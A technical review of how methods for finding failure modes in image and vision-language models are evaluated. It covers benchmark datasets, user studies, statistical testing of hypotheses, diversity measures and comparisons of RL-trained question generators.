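In the CelebA test, the classifier predicts a person's sex, and the text lists the known failures as blond men and women with heavy makeup. But the classifier was right on 98.2% of women wearing lipstick and 70.7% of women without it, which suggests that women without makeup are the weak group. Evaluators should check that a documented failure is present in their own model, just as they would with a planted one.

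### GH-ESD's results on object detection

Waterbirds and CelebA have one main object per picture. *GH-ESD*, by a team at Apple, introduces GESD, a list of documented failures for models that locate objects. The team ran four object detectors on about 12,000 public images of everyday scenes, streets and faces. Three experienced researchers studied the pooled errors and described 21 recurring failures, such as missing closed umbrellas or mistaking dumpsters for trucks. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching individual errors to the descriptions. The team made a similar list of 21 failures for segmentation, the task of outlining objects.

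The team's discovery method, GH-ESD, gets hypotheses from a language model and from image captions, then applies its statistical check to individual objects. The table shows precision-at-k on the detection failures.

| k | FACTS | HiBug | HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 | HiBug2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
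| 20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

GH-ESD also used Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the same language model, HiBug2 nearly matched GH-ESD on the top five objects but fell behind further down the list. On the segmentation failures, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.805, with no competing method for comparison. It completely missed one failure, surfboards on land.

FACTS was designed for classifiers that give each image one label, so the team adapted it by marking a whole image as an error if the detector got any object in it wrong. This loses a lot of information. If a detector misses 5% of faces, independently of one another, a photograph of one person would count as an error 5% of the time, and a photograph of 20 people 64% of the time. A method given only these labels would probably report crowds, even if the detector's main problem is with tilted faces.

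The team measured this effect for one hypothesis, "faces partially hidden by objects". Precision-at-10 was 0.80 when GH-ESD analysed individual faces and 0.60 when it analysed whole images. One hypothesis isn't enough to tell how much this hurt FACTS overall, but the effect was probably large.

The comparison is fair evidence that FACTS doesn't work well on detectors without a better adaptation, but it doesn't fairly test how well FACTS searches for failures. A better test would give FACTS a crop of each object with some of its surroundings. HiBug2 is the more informative competitor because it describes individual objects, although it still combines their errors by image.

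The team also used a discovered failure to improve a detector. Ordinary extra training on bicycle images raised the detector's average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6, while training that emphasised partly hidden bicycles raised it to 33.6. However, the second run used a learning rate five times as high, so the emphasis on partly hidden bicycles may not explain the whole improvement.

### Failures missing from the list

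A documented list contains only the failures that earlier researchers noticed, so a method that finds a new one either gets no credit for it or scores lower on precision.

Konforti and colleagues treat groups that match nothing on the list as possible discoveries, but assess them only by looking at examples. In the digit test, one such group contained pictures in which the model read a 3 on the right as a 2. The discovery is plausible, but it isn't confirmed without a count of how often the model makes the same mistake on other 3s.

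The GESD team removed this problem artificially by replacing the detectors' predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the listed failures. This makes the list complete, so any reported failure that isn't on it is false. But real detectors also make other kinds of errors, and removing those errors makes the listed failures easier to find. The scores may therefore overstate how well the methods would do on a real detector.

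A list of documented failures can also be too coarse. The Waterbirds classifier got most landbirds on water right, so a water background alone doesn't make it fail. Konforti and colleagues found that many of its errors involved landbirds that it identified as medium-sized. About 94% of the birds labeled medium-sized in the dataset are waterbirds. The real failure may be landbirds on water that look medium-sized, and a method that reported exactly this group would have low recall on the documented group, which includes all landbirds on water.

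Some labels are doubtful too. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) describes a version of Waterbirds rebuilt to exclude backgrounds that already contained birds. If a landbird is pasted onto a lake with ducks on it, "waterbird" is not clearly the wrong answer.

### Reuse of the same datasets

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) calls Waterbirds the most commonly used dataset for studying spurious correlations. *SAGE* (2026) lists Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift as standard benchmarks, the same three photographic datasets that Konforti and colleagues used. Researchers who develop a method therefore know which failures it will have to find, and they may unintentionally keep design choices that help it find failures involving backgrounds and hair colour.

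Scores on Waterbirds also no longer distinguish the better methods from one another. The table shows precision-at-10 scores reported in *GH-ESD*, which took most of its competitors' scores from their original papers. NICO++ has photographs of six categories in six contexts, and in this test 95% of the training images in each category share a context.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
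| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| FACTS | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| ViG-FACTS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Domino has a perfect score on Waterbirds but finds little on NICO++. Tuning could explain the difference, but NICO++ may also be harder. Konforti and colleagues measured only 0.53 to 0.72 for Domino on Waterbirds, using different classifiers and a different validation set, so methods can't safely be ranked by scores from separate papers.

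Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found a similar disagreement when testing methods meant to stop models from relying on spurious correlations. The best of 22 methods on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. Their study didn't cover discovery methods, but it's a good reason not to assume that a discovery method that succeeds on Waterbirds will succeed on other datasets.

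The documented failures may not exist in newer models. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues argue in *SpurLens* (2025) that Waterbirds and CelebA were designed for classifiers trained on them, and don't challenge multimodal language models that receive no such training. CLIP, an older vision-language model, did fail on Waterbirds without being trained on it. One version classified 88.7% of the images correctly overall, but only 27.3% in the group where it did worst (*Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, 2023).

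### What a language model may already know

Many papers describe the Waterbirds failure, and a language model was probably trained on some of them. A discovery method that uses the language model could report the failure without learning anything from the classifier. Direct evidence of this is hard to find, but there is better evidence that evaluators sometimes reveal the answer and that language models can often guess it.

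GH-ESD's language-model prompt for Waterbirds includes the fact that the dataset's makers cut birds out of photographs and moved them onto different backgrounds. Its prompt for NICO++ lists all six contexts. GH-ESD still has to find the right images, but the prompts already indicate what to look for. Its perfect score on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that it can discover failures without such hints.

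On GESD, the detection prompt gives the language model only the type of object and the kinds of error to consider. GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.62 using only the hypotheses proposed from this prompt, 0.21 using only those based on image captions, and 0.73 using both. The language model's general knowledge was therefore enough to nearly match HiBug2's 0.63, although GH-ESD still used the images to match and check the proposals. People wrote the list of failures by looking for patterns they could name, which probably made the failures easier to guess.

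*Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* tests a method called RoboShot on Waterbirds. RoboShot uses ChatGPT to list "biased/spurious differences" between landbirds and waterbirds, then removes the corresponding features from CLIP's representation of each image. For one version of CLIP, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 27.9% to 50.4%, which suggests that ChatGPT could identify something useful from the class names alone.

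This needn't involve any memory of the dataset. When RoboShot also strengthened features that the language model identified as genuine, accuracy on the worst group was 54.4% with ChatGPT and 39.9% with GPT-2. OpenAI released GPT-2 several months before the Waterbirds paper appeared, so its training data can't have described the failure, though it could have included the fact that ducks are usually found on water.

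Whether a method relies on memory or on guessing affects how far its results generalise. Memory of Waterbirds would not help with a new dataset, while sensible guesses could still find many ordinary failures. Neither is likely to find a failure that nobody would expect. Changing the language model may not help much, because Hosseini and colleagues found that different models proposed largely the same misleading cues.

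Guessing can be a legitimate part of a method. *Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà et al., 2025) uses a language model to propose possible biases from only a description of the task, then retrieves images to test each one. Only the tests provide information about the particular classifier, so an evaluator should check which proposals the method correctly confirms and which it correctly rejects.

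### Making the test harder to pass by accident

The most direct way to deal with an incomplete list of known failures is to check the unmatched reports by hand. On GESD, only about 27 of GH-ESD's hypotheses matched nothing on the list, so a few people could check them all. HiBug2 had more than 2,300 unmatched descriptions, but checking a random sample of 100 would be enough to estimate the share that are true to within about 10 percentage points. The checkers would need the detectors' original predictions, because the benchmark replaced many of them with correct answers.

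Guimard and colleagues partly automate this step. They label the attributes of existing test photographs by having a second model answer questions about them, then check whether the biases measured with those labels match those their method reported. This covers attributes that the dataset's makers never labelled, but the second model's mistakes can make a true report look false.

Moving to less familiar datasets reduces the effects of reuse. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) reports known biases separately from new ones found in larger datasets, such as a classifier's tendency to mistake ants on flowers for bees. But any published failure can end up in later training data. An evaluator could instead document failures on a private dataset, run other people's methods on it, and publish only the scores until the dataset is due to be replaced. This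 prevents a language model from remembering the failures and makes it difficult to tune a method to them, but a language model can still guess an unsurprising failure.

Evaluators can rule out guessing by changing the correlation so that the obvious answer is wrong. This is easy with Waterbirds because evaluators can paste any bird onto any background.

| Version | Birds on the matching background in training | Expected weak groups |
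|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | Landbirds on water, waterbirds on land |
| Balanced | 50% | None caused by the correlation |
| Reversed | 5% | Landbirds on land, waterbirds on water |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes how to make the balanced version by replacing as few backgrounds as possible. The evaluator would confirm that each classifier has the expected weak groups, then run the discovery method on all three with the same neutral prompt. If the method reports waterbirds on land for all three, its reports reflect what people expect of birds, and its success on the original version should count for little. The composed models that reverse a stereotype work on the same principle.

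An evaluator can reverse the correlation between blond hair and gender in CelebA, but only by discarding most of the images of blond women. The training set has 1,387 blond men, so for men to make up 95% of the blond people, the evaluator can keep just 73 of the 22,880 blond women.

Another option is to test on a correlation that a language model would have little basis for guessing. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. A language model has much less reason to expect a classifier to fail on waterbirds in the city than on waterbirds in a forest. To measure how much the correlation in each dataset hurts a classifier on its worst group, they compared ordinary training with training that gives rare groups more weight. Both datasets scored 1.32, so Citybirds seems to be about as hard for a classifier as Waterbirds.

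## Checking a reported failure on fresh examples

Evaluators can also check a report without a list of known failures. They turn the report into a hypothesis, collect new examples that fit it, and measure whether the model does worse on them. The share of hypotheses that pass is the method's precision over hypotheses.

The new examples have to include those the model gets right. In Plumb and colleagues' zebra example, the classifier's accuracy on zebras with people would appear to be zero if judged only by the returned photographs. An evaluator who collects new photographs of zebras with people, without looking at the classifier's answers, will measure an accuracy of about 90%. If the classifier also gets about 90% of all zebras right, there is no performance gap, and the hypothesis that it does worse on zebras with people is false.

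### Writing a description that can be tested

A hypothesis must be worded so that someone else can tell whether a new photograph fits it. In their user study, Johnson and colleagues told participants not to write "small tennis rackets", because "small" has no clear cutoff, and suggested "tennis rackets designed for children" instead. They also allowed only one group per description. In a pilot, people had written hypotheses such as "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal", which could pass the test even if only one half were true.

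Even clear wording leaves borderline cases. For the hypothesis "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues required at least one person in the picture, and food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth. They applied these rules to the photographs that the participant had marked as fitting the description, without knowing how often the model failed on them or which discovery method had led to the hypothesis. Otherwise they might have been more willing to include a borderline photograph because the model got it wrong.

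### A user study with 180 hypotheses

Johnson and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained on COCO's everyday photographs, with no planted failures. They chose five kinds of object at random from those that the model detected at least half the time: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took the four top-ranked groups from PlaneSpot and the four from Domino. As a baseline, they made four more groups per object from randomly chosen misclassified photographs, for a total of 60 groups.

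Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each saw 12 groups of photographs, four from each source, without knowing which source a group came from. For each group, the student looked at the top 20 photographs, with the model's errors marked, and described one kind of photograph on which the model does worse. This produced 180 hypotheses, with three students per group.

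To test a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank the photographs of that object by similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fit. They dropped the 44 hypotheses with fewer than 15 matching photographs, which left 136. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the matching photographs than on a reference sample.

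| Source of the groups | Hypotheses tested | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 51 | 18 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 41 | 20 | 49% |
| Domino | 44 | 32 | 73% |
| All | 136 | 70 | 51% |

The counts for each source are the ones that fit the published percentages and the total of 136. An appendix to the study lists slightly different counts, which add up to 138.

People who looked at random errors, the baseline, still formed a correct hypothesis about a third of the time, so PlaneSpot's 49% is much less impressive than it would be against a baseline near zero. Only Domino's improvement over the baseline was statistically significant (p < 0.001). That improvement remained significant at every threshold Johnson and colleagues tried between 10 and 40 points, whereas PlaneSpot's was significant only at 30. Domino also did better here than PlaneSpot, although PlaneSpot had found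 more of the planted failures. The difference between the two methods here could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

The effective sample is also smaller than 136. Three students judged each group, and if all three wrote "broccoli on pizza", the same hypothesis counted three times. Each method supplied only 20 groups. If the three hypotheses about a group always succeeded or failed together, the standard error of Domino's 73% would be about 10 points instead of the reported 6.8.

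There were 60 hypotheses per source, so the counts above imply that the 44 dropped hypotheses included nine from the baseline, 19 from PlaneSpot and 16 from Domino. Even if all of Domino's dropped hypotheses were wrong and all of the baseline's were right, Domino would still lead the baseline by 53% to 45%. PlaneSpot's share of correct hypotheses could be anywhere from 33% to 65%, so the study provides little evidence on whether PlaneSpot is better than looking at random errors.

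### Coherence and disagreement between readers

Students found the groups from PlaneSpot and Domino easier to describe than random errors. On average, they marked about 13 of the 20 photographs as fitting their description, compared with 8.8 for the baseline. Earlier evaluations had treated this kind of coherence as a sign that a method works.

In this study, coherence didn't predict whether a hypothesis was correct. The correlation between coherence, measured as the number of matching photographs, and correctness was 0.06 for the two discovery methods. Among hypotheses that fit at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall. With about 85 hypotheses, the true correlation could be as high as roughly 0.27, so a weak relationship is possible, but a coherent group is not enough to confirm a failure.

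Johnson and colleagues weren't surprised by this, because discovery methods look for groups with many errors and can leave out similar photographs that the model got right.

Students also disagreed about what the groups showed. All three wrote equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the 40 groups from PlaneSpot and Domino, and all three hypotheses were different for 30%. The rule for equivalence was generous, since two hypotheses counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so. For 22 of the 48 pairs counted as equivalent, only one annotator did.

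A group of images therefore doesn't have a single precision score until someone has interpreted it. An evaluator who relies on one person's interpretation, especially that of the method's developer, can't tell whether a success came from the method or from that person. Domain experts might also interpret groups differently from students. A radiologist would probably notice things in a group of X-rays that a computer scientist would miss.

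### How the search for matching images affects the gap

CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views highest, so the photographs it returns for a description aren't a random sample of those that fit. They are often easier for the tested model. The model detected broccoli in 58% of all broccoli photographs but in 88% of the 100 that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli". For skis, the detection rate was lower among the top-ranked photographs (62%) than among all of them (74%).

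Johnson and colleagues tried to cancel out this bias by using CLIP's top 100 photographs as the reference sample instead of the whole class. The choice greatly affects the verdict. With the top 100 as the reference, a hypothesis about broccoli passes if accuracy on the matching photographs is 68% or lower, but with the whole class, accuracy must be 38% or lower.

They also tried a contrastive search, which ranks a photograph by how much better it fits the hypothesis than it fits the object's name alone. An ordinary search for "a giraffe with zebras" can return photographs that strongly resemble giraffes but contain no zebras. In a small trial with five hypotheses, 75% of the photographs from the contrastive search fit the description, compared with 48% from the ordinary search. But the model's accuracy on the fitting photographs was 30% with the contrastive search and 47% with the ordinary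 one, a difference nearly as large as the threshold for calling a hypothesis correct.

The table shows the share of correct hypotheses under each approach.

| Source of the groups | CLIP search, CLIP reference sample | CLIP search, whole class as reference | Contrastive search, whole class as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
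| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The ranking is the same in every column, so the study is decent evidence about which source helps people most. It is much weaker evidence about absolute precision, because Domino's figure could be 53% or 89% depending on a choice unrelated to Domino.

The contrastive search also found enough photographs to test 160 of the 180 hypotheses, so many of the 44 original exclusions happened because the earlier search missed suitable photographs. Hypotheses about rare or hard-to-search groups are the most likely to be excluded, so a precision figure based on the rest may not apply to them.

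Another option is to label every example rather than search for a few. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) did this for text by having a language model answer a yes-or-no question about each example, such as whether it was related to Muslims. They compared the resulting groups with 26 groups whose true members they knew. The tested models did significantly worse on seven of the 26. The automatic labels identified all seven and produced one false alarm. Labelling 6,000 comments for one group cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers.

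A vision-language model could label photographs in the same way. This would remove the preference for typical views, but labelling mistakes would still affect the gap. Suppose the tested model's accuracy is 25 points lower on a group than overall, and 30% of the photographs labelled as members don't belong. If its accuracy on those photographs matches its overall accuracy, the measured gap will be only 17.5 points, and the hypothesis will fail a test that requires a 20-point gap. The labelling model may also miss members in dark or cluttered pictures, where the tested model does worst, which would make the gap look smaller still.

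*GH-ESD* uses matching scores instead of yes-or-no membership, partly because noisy groups can distort a fixed gap threshold. Its statistical check depends less on where the group's boundary lies. But with thousands of examples, even a tiny trend can be statistically significant, so the evaluator still has to report how large the difference is.

### Testing automatic descriptions

Johnson and colleagues had people write the hypotheses. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested descriptions that Domino generated automatically and compared them with descriptions from AdaVision, a tool that helps a person search for failures. The person types a description, CLIP retrieves photographs, and the person marks the model's mistakes. AdaVision then looks for similar photographs, and the person can refine the description.

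Gao and colleagues took 30 descriptions from each approach, covering six kinds of object, such as bananas and brooms. For each description, they searched a separate collection of 5 billion images and labelled the first 50 that matched it, leaving out images that AdaVision's users had already seen. They counted a failure when the model named something that wasn't in the picture. The table shows average failure rates for ViT-H/14, a large image classifier, and the smaller ResNet-50. Domino's two versions use different language tools to write descriptions.

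| Description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the object's name | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino with BERT | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino with OFA | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Domino's descriptions picked out somewhat harder photographs, but the average gap was only about 5 to 10 points. One description, of a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom, was clear, yet ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of the new photographs that fit it. The description probably left out whatever caused the original errors.

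These averages also leave out descriptions that were nonsensical or didn't mention the right object, such as "a photo of setup by banana". They made up 61.6% of the descriptions from the BERT version and 33.3% of those from the OFA version. An evaluator calculating precision over hypotheses should count such descriptions as wrong, because a developer can't act on them.

A person spent up to 20 minutes checking and refining AdaVision's descriptions, so the comparison with AdaVision is not a fair test of the search algorithms alone. It does suggest that looking at new examples before settling on a description helps. AdaVision's failures also appeared in images from a different source. On new photographs that fit the 30 AdaVision descriptions, ViT-H/14's accuracy was 72.6% for those from the original collection and 76.7% for those from a Google image search.

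Domino looks much better in Johnson and colleagues' study than here. Using descriptions written by people may explain part of the difference, but the models, photographs and definitions of success also differed. Both studies are several years old, and current vision-language models would probably write better descriptions than either of Domino's versions, though those descriptions would still need the same test.

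### How many images a test needs

A measured gap can be far from the true one if only a few images fit the hypothesis. Its standard error is roughly:

standard error of the gap = √(a(1 − a)/n + r(1 − r)/m)

Here a is the model's accuracy on the n matching images, and r is its accuracy on the m reference images. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction.

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 reference images and on 60% of the matching images. The measured gap is 20 points in every row below, but the uncertainty varies widely between rows.

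| Matching images | Correct | Approximate 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | −6 to 46 points |
| 40 | 24 | 3 to 37 points |
| 200 | 120 | 10 to 30 points |

With 15 images, the model might do better on this group than on the reference set. With 40, it almost certainly does worse, but the gap could be very small or very large. Samples in Johnson and colleagues' study ranged from 15 to 40 images, so many of their individual verdicts are uncertain.

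The next table shows how often a hypothesis would pass a 20-point test for different true gaps. It assumes the evaluator knows the reference accuracy is exactly 80%.

| True gap | Chance of passing with 15 images | Chance of passing with 40 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6% | 0.3% |
| 10 points | 28% | 12% |
| 20 points | 60% | 56% |
| 30 points | 85% | 92% |

These mistakes don't necessarily cancel out over many hypotheses. Small samples will make a method's precision look too high if most of its hypotheses have true gaps of about 10 points, and too low if most have gaps of 30 points. Evaluators can reduce the problem by collecting more images for hypotheses that fall close to the threshold, as long as they decide how many before looking at the new results.

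### Testing many hypotheses at once

Testing more hypotheses produces more false positives. If each of m independent tests has a false-positive rate of α, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − α)^m. As *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) points out, at a 5% rate this chance exceeds 64% for 20 tests and 99% for 100.

A developer cares about how many of the confirmed failures are real. Suppose a method reports 100 hypotheses, of which 10 have a true gap of 30 points and 90 have no gap. With 15 images per hypothesis, the 20-point test would confirm about 8.5 of the real failures and 5.5 of the hypotheses with no gap, so nearly 40% of the confirmed failures would be false. With 40 images per hypothesis, it would confirm about nine real failures and usually no false ones.

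Statistical corrections can limit false positives, but they also make it easier to miss real failures. They require a smaller p-value, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if there is really none. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false-positive rate by the number of tests, so with 100 hypotheses each p-value has to be below 0.0005 instead of 0.05. In the example, the model would have to be wrong on at least 10 of 15 matching images, or 18 of 40, for a hypothesis to pass. A hypothesis with a true gap of 30 points would pass only 15% of the time with 15 images and 79% of the time with 40.

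The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is usually less strict. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its position in the list, divided by the number of tests. The hypothesis with that p-value and all those before it pass. If the tests are independent, the expected share of confirmed hypotheses that are false, called the statistical false discovery rate, is at most 5%. SpotCheck's false discovery rate is similar but requires a list of true failures.

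*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), an early paper on finding failures in tabular data, compared both corrections with alpha-investing. Alpha-investing tests hypotheses in sequence, using part of an error budget on each and regaining some whenever a hypothesis passes. This suits a ranked list because the hypotheses at the top are the most likely to be true.

Another option is to test fewer hypotheses. *Context-Aware Testing* (Rauba, Ruiz Luyten et al., 2024) argues that searching every possible group either produces many false positives or requires a correction so strict that it rejects real failures. Its method, SMART, has a language model propose a small number of plausible failures from a description of the data, then tests each one. On prostate cancer records, the top group SMART found for one model had a 37-point gap on unseen data. The gap was 17 points without the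 testing step, and 26 points for the top group from the best competing method.

SMART works only on tabular data. Because a language model selects which possible failures to test, SMART may never test those that sound implausible. Running fewer tests can improve precision but reduce coverage.

Collecting new images also reduces the number of tests an evaluator has to correct for. A discovery method may examine thousands of groups and report the few that look worst, and some of these will look bad only because the test set happens to contain unusually hard examples. Measuring the gap on matching images from the same test set, including those the model got right, still counts those hard examples, so a proper correction would have to cover every group the method examined. On new images, the evaluator only has to correct for the hypotheses the method reported.

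Johnson and colleagues took their matching photographs from the test set that PlaneSpot and Domino had searched, so their precision figures may be somewhat too high. If new images aren't available, an evaluator can split the test set in half, run the discovery method on one half and check the reported failures on the other.

### Checking generated tests

A method that generates its own tests may report thousands of failing inputs, and someone has to check whether each answer is wrong. In software testing, a procedure that does this check is called an oracle. Duan and colleagues used a vision-language model as the oracle for VLTest and measured how often people agreed with it.

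When a change to the image or text alters the tested model's answer, the oracle makes two separate checks:

1. It compares the changed input with the original and decides whether the original answer still holds. It doesn't see the tested model's answer at this stage, so that answer can't influence the decision.
2. It looks at the tested model's answer and decides whether it is wrong.

VLTest reports a failure only if the original answer is still correct and the model's new answer is wrong. Of 148,314 candidates, the oracle rejected 14.8% because the right answer had changed, 2.1% because the input was invalid or the oracle couldn't decide, and 1.4% because the model had given a correct answer in different words. Rewritten statements about images were a particular problem because they often depend on a number or a word like "all".

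Nine graduate students who weren't among the study's authors labelled a sample of the failures. Two students labelled each input independently, and a third settled disagreements. The students made the same two decisions in the same order, without seeing the oracle's verdict or knowing which method had produced the input. For VLTest's default version, the agreement rates based on these labels range from 88.8% to 94.6%, depending on the task and type of failure.

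The ranges around these figures are wide because each figure rests on a small sample. For example, the students confirmed about 90% of VLTest's joint failures on visual reasoning, with a 95% interval of 75% to 97%. In a joint failure, the model handles the changed image and the changed text separately but fails when they appear together. The students confirmed 80% of the joint failures from a simpler version that combined unfiltered changes at random, with an interval of 56% to 94%. The intervals overlap so much that we can't tell from these samples which version's reported failures are more often valid.

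Duan and colleagues also had the students label 200 joint candidates that the oracle had rejected. The students agreed with 85% to 95% of the rejections, depending on the task and the reason for rejection. If 8% of the 85,390 joint candidates the oracle accepted are false and 10% of the 24,762 it rejected are real, the oracle accepted about 78,600 real failures and rejected about 2,500. It therefore kept about 97% of the real failures among the candidates under these assumptions.

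That figure covers only inputs on which the tested model's answer changed. Suppose an edit turns a red car blue and the model still answers "red". The answer is now wrong, but it hasn't changed, so the input never becomes a candidate. Labelling a sample of inputs on which the answer stayed the same would show how common such failures are.

Duan and colleagues note that even a perfect oracle would confirm only failing inputs, not distinct faults. They sorted 180 joint failures into five types and found that 46 involved spatial relations or similar combinations. This doesn't show that the models do worse on spatial relations than on other things, because they didn't sort the inputs that the models handled correctly. To test this, an evaluator could generate new inputs about spatial relations, keep all the valid ones, and compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on other inputs.

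### Failures outside the reports

Testing reported failures on fresh examples doesn't reveal the ones a method missed, so a method can raise its precision by reporting fewer failures. Johnson and colleagues tested only the four top-ranked groups for each kind of object, so even a perfect score would not have shown how many of the model's failures PlaneSpot or Domino had missed.

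## Comparing methods on a model whose failures are unknown

Suppose two discovery methods each report 20 failure modes in the same vision-language model, and 15 of each method's reports are confirmed on new examples. Both methods have a precision of 0.75. But if one method's 15 confirmed reports describe separate problems and the other's describe versions of a single problem, the first method has found far more distinct problems. Evaluators can't measure recall without a list of known failures, so they use other measures that they expect to rise when a method finds more distinct problems.

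| Measure | What it counts | How it can rise without a new failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Failure discovery rate | Share of valid tests that the model gets wrong | Repeating a test that already works |
| Failures per query | Valid wrong answers per test sent to the model | Repeating a test that already works, or writing fewer invalid tests |
| Embedding diversity | How much the tests differ from one another | Asking the same kind of question about new objects |
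| Number of skills or categories | Different labels that a program gives the tests | Asking easy questions on more subjects |
| Input coverage | Share of possible inputs that the method tried | Trying more inputs, whether or not the model fails |
| Object coverage | Objects with at least one failure | Running more tests on each object |

The first two measures show how easily a method produces wrong answers. *ProEval* (2026), which tests language models, adds the number of tests a method needs to find its first failure. On maths problems, its guided methods needed fewer than 8 tests, while random methods needed 11 to 27. This measure is useful to a developer who wants one example quickly, but it doesn't show whether the method then finds different failures or keeps repeating the first one.

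Both rates also depend on the tested model. Jain and colleagues trained the same questioner against three models, and its failure discovery rate ranged from 47.6% for the smallest to 29.4% for the largest. Methods can be compared on this measure only if they test the same model.

A more indirect approach is to see whether the discovered failures help developers improve the model. *VisionPsy-Nano* reports that training on diagnosed failures worked better than training on the same amount of generic data in all four areas of ability it measured. The diagnoses were therefore useful, but fixing a few large failures could produce this gain even if the method missed many others.

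### Embedding diversity and the Vendi score

A common way to measure repetition is the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different items a collection contains. An evaluator computes the similarity between every pair of items, with each item's similarity to itself set to 1, and divides the resulting matrix by the number of items, n. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁ to λₙ, are never negative and add up to 1, so the evaluator can compute their entropy as if they were probabilities:

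Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi Score of a collection of n items is 1 if all the items are identical and n if they are all completely dissimilar (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026). *The Vendi Score* (2022) interprets a score of m to mean that the collection is as diverse as m completely dissimilar items.

Suppose a method writes 100 questions, 50 identical ones about counting and 50 identical ones about colour, and the two kinds have zero similarity to each other. The eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5, and the Vendi score is 2. If 90 questions are about counting and 10 about colour, the score falls to 1.38, although the method still asked about both. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces versions that are more sensitive to rare items, depending on a number called the order, which is 1 for the standard score. At order 0.1, the 90–10 collection scores 1.90, which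 better suits an evaluator who cares about rare failures.

A larger problem, which no choice of order fixes, is that embeddings measure the similarity of questions rather than failures. "How many dogs are there?" and "How many chairs are there?" mention different objects, so their embeddings may be far apart even if the model fails on both because it can't count. Evaluators also have to decide which questions to include in the score. Jain and colleagues include all valid questions, so a method gets credit for variety among questions the model answered correctly.

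One of their experiments shows that the Vendi score can be misleading. They trained a version of their questioner with a reward for semantic variety but none for varied opening words. It scored 68.5, higher than the full version's 65.0, but it relied on a few question templates and probed fewer skills (118, compared with 126).

### A comparison of six questioners

Jain and colleagues took 1,000 random photographs from COCO and trained a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to write questions about them. The target was a fixed copy of the same model. A larger model checked whether each question was valid and whether the target's answer was wrong.

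The questioner was trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more reward. It received a reward only for valid questions that the target got wrong, and a penalty for invalid ones. The reward was larger if the question differed from earlier successful questions about the same photograph, and also if its opening words were uncommon.

They compared this questioner, called RL below, with five others:

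- **Zero shot:** the same questioner without training.
- **SFT:** a questioner trained on examples from existing collections of failures.
- **Expert iteration:** a questioner retrained five times on its own successful questions.
- **ConMe:** an earlier method that reads the target's first responses before writing further questions.
- **RL+SFT:** a questioner trained on existing collections first and then by reinforcement learning.

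A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the final questions and answers. The last column below is the product of the first two, which gives the number of valid failures per 100 questions.

| Method | Valid questions | Failure discovery rate | Vendi score | Variety of opening words | Skills probed | Skills per question | Failures per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero shot | 83.7% | 32.2% | 56.3 | 0.30 | 109 | 3.06 | 27.0 |
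| SFT | 83.9% | 37.0% | 43.8 | 0.23 | 99 | 3.13 | 31.0 |
| Expert iteration | 88.4% | 38.4% | 53.4 | 0.19 | 103 | 3.10 | 33.9 |
| ConMe | 76.6% | 39.9% | 61.8 | 0.30 | 107 | 3.15 | 30.6 |
| RL | 83.4% | 47.6% | 65.0 | 0.53 | 126 | 3.30 | 39.7 |
| RL+SFT | 86.7% | 50.7% | 85.4 | 0.57 | 109 | 3.27 | 44.0 |

The two reinforcement learning methods scored highest on both measures. Among the other methods, ConMe had the highest failure discovery rate but produced fewer failures per 100 questions than SFT and expert iteration, because almost a quarter of its questions were invalid.

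The diversity scores favour the reinforcement learning methods because the scores resemble what Jain and colleagues rewarded in training. Variety of opening words is the entropy of the questions' first two words, and the reward also depended on how rare those words were. The other methods were not rewarded for this, so a large difference in these scores mainly confirms that the training worked as intended.

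Which of the two looks better also depends on the measure the evaluator chooses. RL+SFT has a much higher Vendi score, but RL probed 17 more skills.

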